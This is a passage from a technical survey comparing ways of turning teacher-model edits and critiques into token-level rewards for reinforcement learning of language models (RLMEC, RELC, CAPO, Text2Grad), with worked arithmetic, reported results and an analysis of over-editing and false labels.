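The answers in an edited pair are easier to tell apart because Claude 2 wrote part of only one of them, and its style can reveal which one was edited. A rule that always picks the longer answer would be right on all four printed examples. High accuracy on such pairs shows that the reward model recognises Claude 2's edits, which is useful only to the extent that those edits improve the answers.

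The lower figure, 58.2%, is also ambiguous. If the baseline was tested on edited pairs, it had never been trained on that kind of comparison. If it was tested on the original pairs, 58.2% may be close to the highest achievable accuracy, because with the random reversals a single simulated choice agreed with the majority of three others only about 57% of the time. In that case, the two reward models were tested on different pairs. This could also explain why both margins of error are 1.8 points. On the same number of pairs, the margin at 85.2% should be about a quarter smaller than at 58.2%.

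A fair test would give both reward models the same pairs of unedited answers, with choices that several people agreed on.

### Training time

PPO with token rewards reached its best performance in 2 hours on eight A100 GPUs, compared with 4 hours for standard PPO. Training the token reward model took 0.3 hours, compared with 0.2 for the standard reward model. Xu and colleagues attribute the faster PPO training to denser and more accurate rewards, which is plausible because the policy learns something from every token.

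But they give no training time for PPO with edited pairs and one score per answer, so the time saved could come from the edits rather than from the token rewards. Larger rewards could also speed up training. If the token rewards for an answer add up to more than the single score did, the drift penalty restrains the policy less, and the policy moves away from its starting point sooner. The reported hours also leave out the time Claude 2 needed to write the edits.

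### Claude as editor and judge

Claude 2 made the edits, and a Claude model judged the results. If Claude favors certain phrasings, the edits introduced them, the reward model learned to reward them, and the judge's preference for them raised the policy's win rate.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of bias in *Preference Leakage*. They trained small models on answers written by GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had the two larger models judge contests between these students. Their score is how far the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the two judges' average for that student, as a percentage of that average. For example, if GPT-4o gives its student 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

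| Relation between the model that made the training data and the judge | Excess |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Different model from the same series | 8.9% |
| Model from an older series by the same company | 2.8% |
| Same model, but the student learned from its preferences between answers | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to what Xu and colleagues did, because their policy never copies Claude's text and Claude's preferences affect it only through the reward model. An excess of 5.2% on a win rate of 50% is 2.6 points, about half of the 5.1-point gain. This is a rough guide at best, because Li and colleagues didn't test Claude and the bias varied a great deal between models. It was close to zero with GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 as the two judges.

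Much of the bias they found came from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits but keep the content, the excess for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking Claude to be impartial would probably not have helped. A judge from another company would have been a better check and would have cost little, since Dubois and colleagues put the cost of 1,000 simulated judgements at $12.

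## Critiques that mark good and bad spans

A teacher can also point out a fault without correcting it. It quotes the words it judges faulty, or gives the number of a faulty step, and a program lowers the reward for those tokens. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to mark phrases in the texts the policy writes during training. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses one to list the wrong steps in mathematical solutions. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a teacher's critiques to train a reward model that writes its own critiques.

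### From a remark to a token reward

Suppose the answer is "Take two aspirin every hour with food", and the teacher calls the dose dangerous and quotes "every hour" as the bad span. A program finds the quotation at characters 18 to 27, splits the answer into tokens, and gives −1 to those in that range. Tokens in a good span get +1, and all others get 0. Wang and colleagues locate spans by character because their teacher, GPT-4o, and their policy split text into tokens differently. Where the boundaries do not line up, the affected tokens get 0.

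The critique does not penalise "with food", although the edit gave both words negative labels. It does penalise "every", which the edit left neutral.

With PPO, the penalty also reaches words outside the span, because a token's advantage includes the rewards on later tokens. The table compares the two labels of −1 with a single reward of −2 on the last word. It leaves out the value model and the drift penalty, and uses γλ = 0.95.

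| Word | Span label | Advantage from span labels | Advantage from one score of −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 0 | −1.67 | −1.47 |
| two | 0 | −1.76 | −1.55 |
| aspirin | 0 | −1.85 | −1.63 |
| every | −1 | −1.95 | −1.71 |
| hour | −1 | −1.00 | −1.81 |
| with | 0 | 0 | −1.90 |
| food | 0 | 0 | −2.00 |

Span labels keep PPO from penalizing the words after the fault, but not the words before it. PPO therefore still needs its value model and many other answers to learn that "Take two aspirin" can begin good advice.

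Wang and colleagues emphasise a different benefit, which is that a reward counts more at a fault when it is placed there instead of on the last token. With a discount factor of 0.95 per token, it counts about 2.8 times as much for a fault 20 tokens before the end. This benefit depends on the developer's settings and disappears when γ and λ are both 1.

### Where the matching fails

If the teacher paraphrases the answer, for example by writing "two aspirin an hour", the program finds no matching phrase to label. Wang and colleagues require exact quotations and discard any that do not appear in the answer. The share of quotations without a match was 0.93% for code, 1.30% for summaries and 2.47% for open-ended questions, so paraphrase is a small problem with a capable teacher.

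Errors caused by repeated phrases are harder to detect. Suppose a critique quotes "every hour" to mark the error in "Drink water every hour and take one aspirin every hour". The quotation matches twice, and a program that takes the first match penalises the advice about water. This mistake would not appear in the rates above, because the quotation counts as matched. Wang and colleagues give no rule for choosing between matches. A longer quotation, such as "aspirin every hour", would match only once, but it would also penalise more harmless words.

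A critique can't quote missing content as a bad span. In one example from *Text2Grad*, the critique is that a summary leaves out a character's fear that a manuscript will be rejected. The spans marked as bad are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", which are both in the summary. The instructions allow this because they count a phrase as bad if more important content could replace it. That makes some sense for a summary, where space is short, but it would make less sense to penalise "every four hours" because the answer lacks a warning about bleeding.

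Some faults lie in how words combine. Cao and colleagues' instructions to their critic include a sentence claiming that women should not bother with physics. The example annotation marks "even bother with" and "just not cut out for it" as toxic, but not "women", the word that makes those phrases offensive here. Neither phrase is offensive in most sentences. A policy that learns from many texts may learn this connection, since its probabilities depend on the earlier words, but the labels alone do not identify the cause.

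Numbering the steps of a solution avoids having to search it for quoted text. Xie and colleagues split a solution at line breaks, number the pieces and ask only for the numbers of the wrong ones. This makes the labels coarser, because every token in a faulty step gets the same penalty.

### RELC: consulting a critic during training

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic* (Cao et al., EMNLP 2024) introduces a method called RELC, for "Rewards from Language model Critique", also known as DRLC. A fixed critic reads each new text from the policy, along with a task description and usually three worked examples, and quotes the relevant spans. The method doesn't train a new token-level reward model.

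The reward for a token is

r = α₁ × (score for the whole text) + α₂ × (label from the critic),

where the score for the whole text goes only to the last token. For the task of writing positive text, α₁ was 1 and α₂ was 0.2.

In an invented example, the review "The film was quite boring but well acted" has a score of −2. The critic marks "quite boring" as negative and "well acted" as positive, so "quite" and "boring" get −0.2 each and "well" gets 0.2. "Acted" is the last word, so it also receives the whole-text score and gets 0.2 − 2 = −1.8. A word of praise therefore still gets most of the penalty. Cao and colleagues chose small weights for the critic because they regard the whole-text score as the real measure of success.

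The experiments used either GPT-2 large as the policy and GPT-3.5 as the critic, or Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as both. The results in the table are for GPT-2 large unless labeled Llama 2.

| Measure | PPO | RELC |
|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations of negative prompts | 43.1% | 59.1% |
| Positive continuations of neutral prompts | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| Average highest toxicity, lower is better | 0.218 | 0.133 |
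| Average highest toxicity, Llama 2 | 0.276 | 0.176 |
| Preference score for summaries | 3.25 | 3.88 |
| Word overlap with human summaries (ROUGE-1) | 30.8 | 29.3 |

Cao and colleagues took the PPO figures for sentiment and for GPT-2's toxicity from earlier papers, so differences in training could explain part of those gains. The Llama 2 result is more informative because the policy improved without help from a stronger model. For summarization, five raters also read 200 samples and preferred RELC's summaries on coverage, coherence and factual accuracy.

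RELC also did better than the sentence-by-sentence rewards of Wu and colleagues. Under the same sampling settings, the average highest toxicity was 0.050 for RELC and 0.081 for their method. Both use the Perspective scorer, but RELC also uses GPT-3.5 as a critic to label what is toxic. Training on the critic's labels alone beat training on the whole-text score alone, so the labels are useful even without Perspective. RELC's gain therefore comes from this extra information as well as from better placement of the rewards.

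To test whether it matters which tokens the critic rewards, Cao and colleagues gave the rewards to random tokens, keeping the overall share of rewarded tokens about the same. The random rewards did not improve learning. But random assignment also penalises clean texts as often as toxic ones, so the test removes the critic's judgement of the whole text as well as its judgement of individual words. Shuffling the labels within each text would remove only the judgement of individual words.

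The critic also has to be able to judge what the whole-text score measures. When that score was ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, the critic's labels did not significantly speed up learning on ROUGE-1. The critic is not given the human summary, so it can only guess which words should match. The preference score did rise faster in the same experiment, which suggests the critic's labels were improving the summaries in ways ROUGE-1 does not measure.

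For detoxification and summarization, the critic marks only faults. With no positive labels, a policy can reduce its penalties by writing less, as happened in *TLCR*. The whole-text score counteracts this, as does the requirement that each text have between 30 and 50 new tokens during training. Because the texts were this short, the experiments show little about how the method would work on answers of several hundred tokens.

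### CAPO: penalties for faulty steps

Credit Assignment Policy Optimization (CAPO) applies critiques to GRPO, which otherwise gives every token of a solution the same advantage. Xie and colleagues, at Renmin University of China and Tencent, also call the critic during training without fine-tuning it. Their critics have 70 or 72 billion parameters, and their policies have between 1 and 7 billion.

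The critic receives the policy's numbered steps and a correct solution. It is instructed to check each step on its own and not to count a step as wrong merely because it uses an earlier wrong result. This addresses a problem in RLMEC, whose rewriter has difficulty with tokens after the first mistake. In the problem about a waiter's customers, the critic should mark 12 − 15 = 3 as wrong but not 14 + 3 = 17.

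Each token's reward is

For each token, R is 2 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and it is reduced by 1 if the token is in a faulty step.

Suppose the policy writes two four-step solutions, both starting from 12 customers. One subtracts 15 to get 3, adds 14 to get 17, and answers 17. The other adds 14 and gets 28 instead of 26, but then uses the correct total to compute 26 − 15 = 11, and answers 11. Only the second step of each solution is faulty.

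GRPO and CAPO turn rewards into advantages by subtracting the mean over a group of solutions and dividing by the standard deviation. If all eight steps have the same number of tokens, the mean in CAPO is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 1.09.

| Step | Reward, answer 17 | Advantage, answer 17 | Reward, answer 11 | Advantage, answer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.69 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 2, faulty | −1 | −1.61 | 1 | 0.23 |
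| 3 | 0 | −0.69 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.69 | 2 | 1.15 |

GRPO would give every step of the wrong solution −1 and every step of the right one 1. CAPO penalizes the faulty step in the wrong solution more than the sound steps, but it still makes those sound steps less probable and the faulty step in the right solution more probable.

The critique matters most when all the solutions in a group have the same outcome. If every solution has a wrong final answer, GRPO gives them all an advantage of 0, and the model learns nothing from them. CAPO gives sound steps an advantage of 0.58 and faulty steps −1.73, whether every solution in the group is like the first or every one is like the second. This fits Xie and colleagues' observation that critiques help most late in training, when many solutions have the same outcome.

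With an outcome weight of 2 and a process weight of 1, every token in a correct solution gets a higher reward than any token in an incorrect one. If both weights were 2, a faulty step in a correct solution would get 0, the same as a sound step in an incorrect one. When the process weight was raised to 5, the policy learned to write long strings of simple, correct steps, and its accuracy fell.

The exact ratio matters less than one would expect from the argument. For Xie and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter policy, process weights of 0.1, 1, 2 and 5 give average scores of about 29.3, 30.2, 29.5 and 26.2 on the three mathematics tests they list. Equal weights did best on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, scoring 51.1 against 47.6 for the recommended ratio.

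### How CAPO handles unreliable critiques

One critique may miss an error or report one that isn't there, so Xie and colleagues usually sample four and combine them. Suppose all four mark step 2 of the first solution, two also mark step 3, and one marks step 4. The table shows the token rewards under four rules for combining the critiques.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
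| All four agree | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| At least half agree | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Any one is enough | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Penalty equals the share of votes | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

If four critiques each find a real error 80% of the time and wrongly mark a sound step 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, requiring all four to agree catches only 41% of errors and wrongly marks 0.2% of sound steps. Requiring at least two to agree catches 97% of errors but wrongly marks 18% of sound steps. In practice, the mistakes will not be independent, because all four critiques come from the same model with the same instructions, and voting removes random mistakes but not those the model makes every time.

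The next table gives average scores on the mathematics tests. The third column is for GRPO with both its usual check of the final result and a language model's verdict on the whole answer.

| Policy | GRPO | GRPO with whole-answer verdict | CAPO, one critique | CAPO, all four agree | CAPO, at least half agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 31.2 | 31.1 | 34.4 | 33.7 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 21.6 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
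| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 28.8 | 28.9 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 13.4 | 13.7 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 13.9 |

CAPO and GRPO with whole-answer verdicts both get extra judgements from a language model, but only CAPO ties them to steps. The verdicts hardly changed GRPO's scores, while CAPO with voting raised all of them. This is better evidence that the placement of judgements matters than RELC's random rewards.

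The size of the gain is uncertain. On the largest policy, CAPO's best result in the table leads GRPO by 3.6 points. Half of that comes from AIME 2024, where the score rose from 3.6% to 10.8%, a gain of about two problems out of 30. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama policy, the lead comes mainly from another competition set, AMC 2023, and the MATH500 score did not change. The best voting rule also differed between policies, and choosing it after seeing the results makes the gains look larger. Xie and colleagues suggest that small models benefit from strict agreement and larger ones from looser rules, but the 3-billion-parameter policy already did better with the looser rule.

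Withholding the correct solution from the critic made little difference. The largest policy scored 32.4 in mathematics instead of 33.1, and its average over all tests changed by only 0.1. Xie and colleagues' result suggests that a critic about ten times the size of the policy can check these steps well enough without the solution, although they had argued that the correct answer makes the critic much more reliable. CAPO still needs the correct final answer for its other reward.

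Under the instructions, however, the critic is supposed to list faulty steps only if it judges the solution incorrect. A solution that contains a faulty step but reaches the right answer therefore gets no penalty unless the critic still judges it incorrect.

CAPO also takes a lot of compute. The policy generates 16 solutions to each question and each solution gets four critiques, so each question requires 64 calls to a model with at least 70 billion parameters. One pass through the 7,500 training questions in the MATH collection would take 480,000 calls.

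Correctness is different from credit as Zhang defines it. A wrong step may not affect the final answer if the policy later repairs it, and a correct step can be useless. Xie and colleagues chose correctness because it is easier to judge than a step's effect on the final answer. The drawback is that long, simple solutions appeared when they gave correctness too much weight.

### Text2Grad: training a model to write the critiques

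Text2Grad reduces the cost by calling the large teacher only once per example, before reinforcement learning starts. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, asked GPT-4o to reason about an answer, write a critique, and then list good and bad spans that the critique supports. For code, they also gave GPT-4o the program's test results. The annotations for all three tasks cost about $73.

The reward model starts as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It learns to write GPT-4o's critique and list of spans as ordinary text, whereas TLCR's classifier outputs a number for each token. During reinforcement learning, the reward model criticises each new answer, and a program turns its spans into rewards of 1, −1 and 0. PPO trains on these rewards and the drift penalty, with no score for the whole answer.

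As in TLCR, the token rewards are summed, so a long good phrase gets more reward than a short one that makes the same point. For summaries, the instructions set a maximum of two good and two bad phrases, which limits how much reward a policy could gain by padding.

Wang and colleagues compared Text2Grad with PPO trained on whole-answer scores. They also tested a version in which GPT-4o listed the spans without first reasoning or writing a critique.

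| Test | PPO | Text2Grad without reasoning | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overlap with human text (ROUGE-L) | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Code, average of four test sets | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |
| MT-Bench | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.58 |

Text2Grad leads on every test, with a 2.9-point lead on ROUGE-L, assuming a 0-to-100 scale. Wang and colleagues give this lead as 6.7 points in their discussion, but that is its lead over direct preference optimization. The version without reasoning did worse than PPO on code and AlpacaEval, so finer labels can be worse than a single score if they mark the wrong words.

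Labelling more tokens did not help either. When the labels covered about 70% of the tokens in each summary instead of about 30%, ROUGE-L fell to 0.196, no better than supervised fine-tuning. Many of the extra labels fell on words such as "the" and "of", which have little to do with quality. Giving nouns and verbs more weight within each span also lowered the score, to 0.237. Spans that people had marked gave a score of 0.286, almost as high as GPT-4o's spans.

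PPO's reward model learned from preference pairs or test results, while Text2Grad's learned from GPT-4o, so these results do not isolate the effect of the spans. The closest control trained a step-by-step reward model on GPT-4o's labels of whole clauses or blocks of code as right or wrong. It scored 0.254 on summaries and 60.3% on code, below ordinary PPO. GPT-4o's involvement is therefore not enough to explain the gain, although the control's labels covered only correctness, not qualities such as clarity.

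The reward model and its teacher, GPT-4o, often mark different tokens as faulty. On open-ended questions, GPT-4o had marked only 46% of the tokens that the reward model labeled negative, and the reward model labeled negative only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked. Agreement was much higher on code, where the figures were 84% and 71%.

Human annotators rated the reward model's critiques and spans more favorably. Three annotators per task checked them for 100 answers and accepted 94% for code, 86% for summaries and 82% for open-ended questions. But they judged spans that the model had already chosen and explained, so these rates don't account for faults it missed. A better test would have annotators mark the faults before seeing the critique.

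### Critique or edit

These methods train the policy on numbers derived from a critique, without showing it the critique's explanation of what is wrong. In one coding problem, a function has to decide whether joining two strings of brackets, in either order, can produce a balanced string. Text2Grad's critique points out that the function fails to try both orders and lists the missing checks. The policy receives only negative numbers on an existing line of the loop and positive numbers on the rest of the code. The explanation helps the reward model choose the line and helps a person check that choice, but the policy can't use it to learn what to write.

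An edit gives the policy better wording, so the policy can learn "four" from a revision even if it almost never writes "four" in that place. After a critique, the policy has to find the better word by sampling, and a penalty on an unlikely word can make another bad word more likely, as the arithmetic for FIGA showed. Critiques therefore suit policies that already produce some good answers. CAPO's policies did, since each writes 16 attempts per question and usually has some training in mathematics.

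An edit doesn't show the reason for a change. When the teacher deletes "with food", the deletion could correct a fault or merely shorten the sentence. A critic has to name a fault before it can mark a span, which should reduce needless labels. *Text2Grad* reports poor results without reasoning, which supports this, though that experiment did not include edits.

When a response omits a warning, an edit gives better labels than a critique, because the revision contains the warning, whose tokens can be labelled positive. A critique can only describe what is missing and penalise nearby tokens.

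Critiques usually require the teacher to write less than edits do. For answers averaging about 276 tokens, GPT-4o used about 40 tokens to list the spans, in addition to those in the critique itself, whereas an edit has to reproduce nearly the whole answer. This difference matters most when a critic is used throughout training, as in RELC and CAPO.

RLMEC's teacher does some critiquing and some editing, since it locates the first wrong step before rewriting the solution. None of the three critique methods' labels were compared with labels from the same teacher's edits of the same answers, so their scores don't show which kind of label trains a better policy.

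## How label quality depends on the teacher's editing

Edit distance turns any revision, good or bad, into labels. If the teacher misjudges an answer, the labelling program cannot detect the error, and training gives it the same weight as a sound correction.

### Four kinds of false label

The examples below come from the aspirin answer, "Take two aspirin every hour with food", and from the waiter problem used in RLMEC, where the correct answer is 11 (12 customers, minus 15 who leave, plus 14 who arrive).

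| What the teacher does | Example | False labels |
|---|---|---|
| Misses an error | Corrects "every hour" but leaves "two", when the right dose is one | "two" stays neutral |
| Over-edits | Drops "with food" | "with" and "food" become negative |
| Introduces an error | Writes "every four minutes" | "minutes" becomes positive |
| Repairs the wrong place | Leaves 12 − 15 = 3 and changes 14 + 3 = 17 to 14 + 3 = 11 | "3" stays neutral, "17" becomes negative, "11" becomes positive |

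The harm from each kind of editing mistake depends on the method. FIGA gives its largest weight to positive tokens, so errors the teacher introduces harm it most. In the preference pairs of Xu and colleagues, a missed error appears in both texts and has little effect, but the reward model learns to score every over-edit above the original. The misplaced repair is the hardest mistake to catch, because the revised solution ends in the right answer and so passes any check of the final result, even though it trains the policy to write false arithmetic.

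### When most negative labels are false

Over-editing does more damage than it seems to, because most tokens in a typical answer are fine. Take an invented answer of 200 tokens, 6 of them wrong. The teacher changes 80% of the wrong tokens and 5% of the right ones. On average, that makes 4.8 wrong tokens and 9.7 right tokens negative, so only 33% of the negative labels are correct. In general, the share is

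w × h / (w × h + (1 − w) × f),

where w is the fraction of tokens that are wrong, h the fraction of wrong tokens the teacher changes, and f the fraction of right tokens it changes.

| Wrong tokens out of 200 | Wrong tokens changed | Right tokens changed | Negative labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | 5% | 33% |
| 6 | 100% | 5% | 38% |
| 6 | 80% | 1% | 71% |
| 40 | 80% | 5% | 80% |
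| 2 | 80% | 5% | 14% |

The share of correct labels more than doubles if the teacher leaves error-free text alone, but hardly rises if the teacher finds every error. The last two rows also show that the same teacher produces worse labels as the policy improves, because there are fewer real errors to find and just as many harmless words to change.

Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. In the first row, 94.6% of the 200 tokens get the right label, but a teacher that changed nothing would score 97%. The 81.4% accuracy reported in *TLCR* has the same weakness.

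Training on many answers reduces the effect of over-edits if they are scattered. Suppose the teacher removes a harmless phrase 5% of the time and a dangerous one 80% of the time, and otherwise leaves both alone. A classifier trained as in *TLCR* would ideally score them at −0.05 and −0.8, which is a usable difference. Averaging doesn't help when the teacher makes the same unnecessary edit every time. If it always replaces "fake" with "artificially generated", "fake" gets the same score as a real error.

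### Finding an error, with and without a reference answer

Correcting an answer requires finding the mistake and fixing it, and early models were much better at fixing mistakes than finding them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested several leading models of the time on finding logical mistakes. The models struggled even when the mistakes were objective and unambiguous, but their results improved across five reasoning tasks when Tyen and colleagues told them where the mistake was.

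Among the four edit-based methods, only that of Xu and colleagues relies on the teacher to find the faults unaided. The other three also give it a reference answer to draw on. (The prompt printed in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* puts the faulty solution where the correct one should go. This is presumably a misprint, as the text and the rewriter's own prompt both have the correct solution there.)

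Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, measured how much a reference helps a model find the first wrong step in an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. They tested six models on 1,002 solutions from a school-level set, VtG, and 2,077 from a harder set, PRM800K. Each model worked under three conditions: with only the problem and the incorrect solution, with a reference solution added, or with a corrected version of the incorrect solution. The model wrote the corrected version itself, using the reference and making only the edits needed. The table gives the percentage of first errors each model located.

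| Model | VtG, no reference | VtG, reference | VtG, corrected version | PRM800K, no reference | PRM800K, reference | PRM800K, corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
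| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72B | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

Choosing a step at random would succeed 18.3% of the time on VtG and 9.5% on PRM800K. The reference adds between 4 and 15 points for every model except Qwen2.5-Math, but these models still miss more than a third of the errors on school problems. All six models are newer than the teachers in the four edit-based methods and well behind the models of 2026, so the percentages help in judging the published labels but not what a teacher could do today.

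A reference solution often fails to help because it uses a different method from the student's. In one of Srivatsa and colleagues' examples, the student's solution has six steps and an unknown x, while the reference has three steps and no unknown. Few of the steps correspond, so comparing them doesn't show where the student went wrong. A corrected version of the student's solution keeps the student's method, so the first difference between the original and the correction is much more likely to be the error.

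This is encouraging for minimal edits. It also suggests that RLMEC's teacher might locate the error better if it rewrote the solution first, since most of these models did better after writing a correction.

The corrections were better than the location scores might lead one to expect. Srivatsa and colleagues checked 90 of them by hand, and for most models more than 93% were correct. For Qwen2.5-Math, only 69.6% were correct. It often left the first error in place and wrote false deductions later in the solution until the result matched the reference, which is the misplaced repair in the table of false labels.

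In Srivatsa and colleagues' example, Qwen2.5-Math could solve the same step correctly when it worked on the problem alone. Across all the models, solving a problem was only weakly related to locating the error in someone else's attempt. Locating the error depended much more on how closely the reference matched the student's work. A developer who picks a teacher by its math test scores may therefore get a model that edits poorly.

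A reference can also cause over-editing, because the teacher may copy its wording as well as its content. In FIGA's prompt for answers that lacked detail, Guo and colleagues even told ChatGPT to replace "synonymous content" with the reference's version if necessary. Edit distance then labels the replaced word negative and the new one positive, although a synonym isn't a fault.

### Wrong references

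A reference answer may be wrong. Experts audited six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) and found flaws in the materials or the grading of all six. For two of them, the repairs included corrections to the reference solutions. If a teacher edits a correct answer to match a wrong reference, it reverses the labels on the tokens that matter most.

Some ways of selecting examples make this worse. RLMEC sends Claude 2 only answers that disagree with the reference. Suppose 30 of 1,000 references are wrong and the policy solves 60% of the problems. Among the 970 problems with correct references, 388 answers are wrong and go to the teacher. Nearly all of the other 30 answers go too, because almost any answer disagrees with a wrong reference, and they make up about 7% of the answers the teacher receives. If the policy later solves 95% of the problems, it gets only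 about 49 of the 970 wrong, and the share with wrong references rises to about 38%. The share rises because the policy makes fewer real mistakes while the number of wrong references stays the same.

The remedy is to recheck references that repeatedly differ from the policy's answers, starting with problems where several independent attempts reach the same "wrong" answer.

### When no reference exists

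Without a reference, the teacher's own ability limits the quality of the labels. On PRM800K, GPT-4o found the first error in 39% of faulty solutions when it had no reference. A teacher that can't find the error may still edit the answer if told to improve it. It then changes what it can judge, such as tone, wording and length, so the labels train the policy on those changes and leave the real error marked as neutral.

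How often this happens depends on the task. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved over 90% of the problems in each corrected benchmark at least once in four attempts. A current teacher will often know the answer to well-posed questions at that level, but one that solves a problem only once in four attempts is unreliable for a single edit. The harder cases are open research questions, specialised facts, and long pieces of work where nobody has established what a good answer would be.

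The method depends on a teacher model that edits better than the policy writes. For the strongest existing policy, a developer would need another source of knowledge, such as test results, retrieved documents or a person.

None of the four papers on edit labels changes only the teacher, so they don't show how much a better editor would improve the policy. The paper on RLMEC mentions GPT-4 and human annotators as possible teachers but varies only the size of the rewriter. The closest training comparison is in Text2Grad, where spans marked by people and spans marked by GPT-4o gave almost the same result on summaries. Srivatsa and colleagues compared different models on the same correction task but didn't train a policy on the results. The gap they found, between 93% and 70% correct revisions, suggests that the choice of teacher can matter a great deal.

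### False alarms

Every solution in Srivatsa and colleagues' test contained an error. A model that always marks some step as wrong can do well on such a test and still be a bad teacher, because in practice many answers are correct and it should leave them unchanged.

ProcessBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests models on both faulty and sound solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains that a model must either identify the earliest wrong step or conclude that every step is correct, and that ProcessBench reports accuracy separately for each kind of solution. The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, so it is lower than their simple average when they differ. A model that locates the error in 80% of faulty solutions but accepts only 40% of sound ones scores 53%, while the simple average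 would be 60%.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes error detection as difficult even for strong verifiers, based on benchmark papers from 2025. Models have improved a lot since then.

An editor also has to do more than find the earliest error, because the edit must deal with everything after it. PRMBench requires a model to find all the wrong steps as well as the first, according to *GPRM* (2026). *LSR-Ben* (2026) requires only the earliest, on the grounds that it is hard to say whether a later step is wrong if it correctly uses an earlier wrong result. Edit labels happen to count such a step as wrong. In the waiter problem, even a perfect edit gives the correctly added "17" a negative label. If we count such labels as false, then some false labels are not caused by the teacher's mistakes.

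*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, shows that error flags can be unreliable in mostly sound text. A language model flagged wrong steps, and an expert checked the flags. In solutions with correct final answers, only 7 of the 15 flags pointed to real errors. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 70%, but the calculation for the 200-token answer also predicts a low share, since errors are rare in solutions that end correctly. A program that checked only arithmetic was much more reliable, with 171 of the 189 flags that the expert read (90%) pointing to real errors. Together, the two checks still found only 36% of the flawed steps in solutions with correct final answers.

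### Over-editing in grammar correction

Researchers on grammar correction have studied over-editing for years, because language models tend to polish sentences that contain no mistakes. Their usual benchmarks give more weight to *precision*, the share of a model's changes that match the annotators' corrections, than to *recall*, the share of the annotators' corrections that the model makes. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that, in this field, a wrong change counts as worse than a missed error. The same preference makes sense for negative labels, because a false label trains the policy to avoid good text, while a missed error only means that the policy doesn't learn from it.

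*Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested prompts that ask for minimal edits. With a plain request to fix all errors, the open model Qwen3-8B had a precision of 45% and a recall of 47%. Instructing it to make minimal, precise edits without paraphrasing raised precision to 56% and lowered recall to 28%. For every 100 corrections the annotators made, the plain prompt produced about 47 matching changes and 57 others, while the minimal prompt produced about 28 matching changes and 21 others. Some of the changes that didn't match will be valid alternatives that the annotators didn't choose.

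The instruction that all four edit-based methods rely on does work, but it also makes the model miss more errors. In Karpo and Chernodub's tests, recall fell by 6 to 22 points, depending on the model.

Better prompts recovered part of the loss. Adding eight worked examples raised recall again for six of the seven models. A list of 25 categories of grammatical error helped some of the strongest models but not all. Putting several sentences into one request also made the models edit less, perhaps because each sentence got less attention. With a refined prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.3 on a standard test, slightly below the best single model trained for the task, which scored 78.7.

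A developer could easily try the same techniques when asking for revised answers. The list of categories is the hardest to adapt, because answer quality, unlike grammar, has few agreed rules.

Another approach separates finding errors from avoiding unnecessary edits. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) first prompts GPT-3.5 to correct as much as possible, then uses a smaller trained model to fix the overcorrections. On three test sets, precision rose from around 50% to between 63% and 79%, while recall fell by 5 to 12 points. To apply this to token labels, one would let the teacher edit freely, then check each change separately before using it as a label.

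### Over-editing in code

Code allows a stricter test, because researchers can break a working program in a known place. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions. Half of the bugs needed a change to a single token. They then asked leading models to fix the functions and measured the excess edit,

E = d(repair, buggy version) − d(original, buggy version),

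where d is the Levenshtein distance in tokens divided by the length of the longer text. A repair that only undoes the planted bug has an excess of 0.

The excess averaged 0.195 over 50 combinations of model and settings, among repairs that passed the tests. For a 100-token function with a one-token bug, this means at least 20 edits when one would be enough, so about 5% of the edits would be necessary. In one case, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 to fix a single wrong line. An extra edit isn't always a mistake, since a bug may have several good fixes. But an annotator examined 100 of the large repairs and found unnecessary changes in 82.3% of those with a clear verdict.

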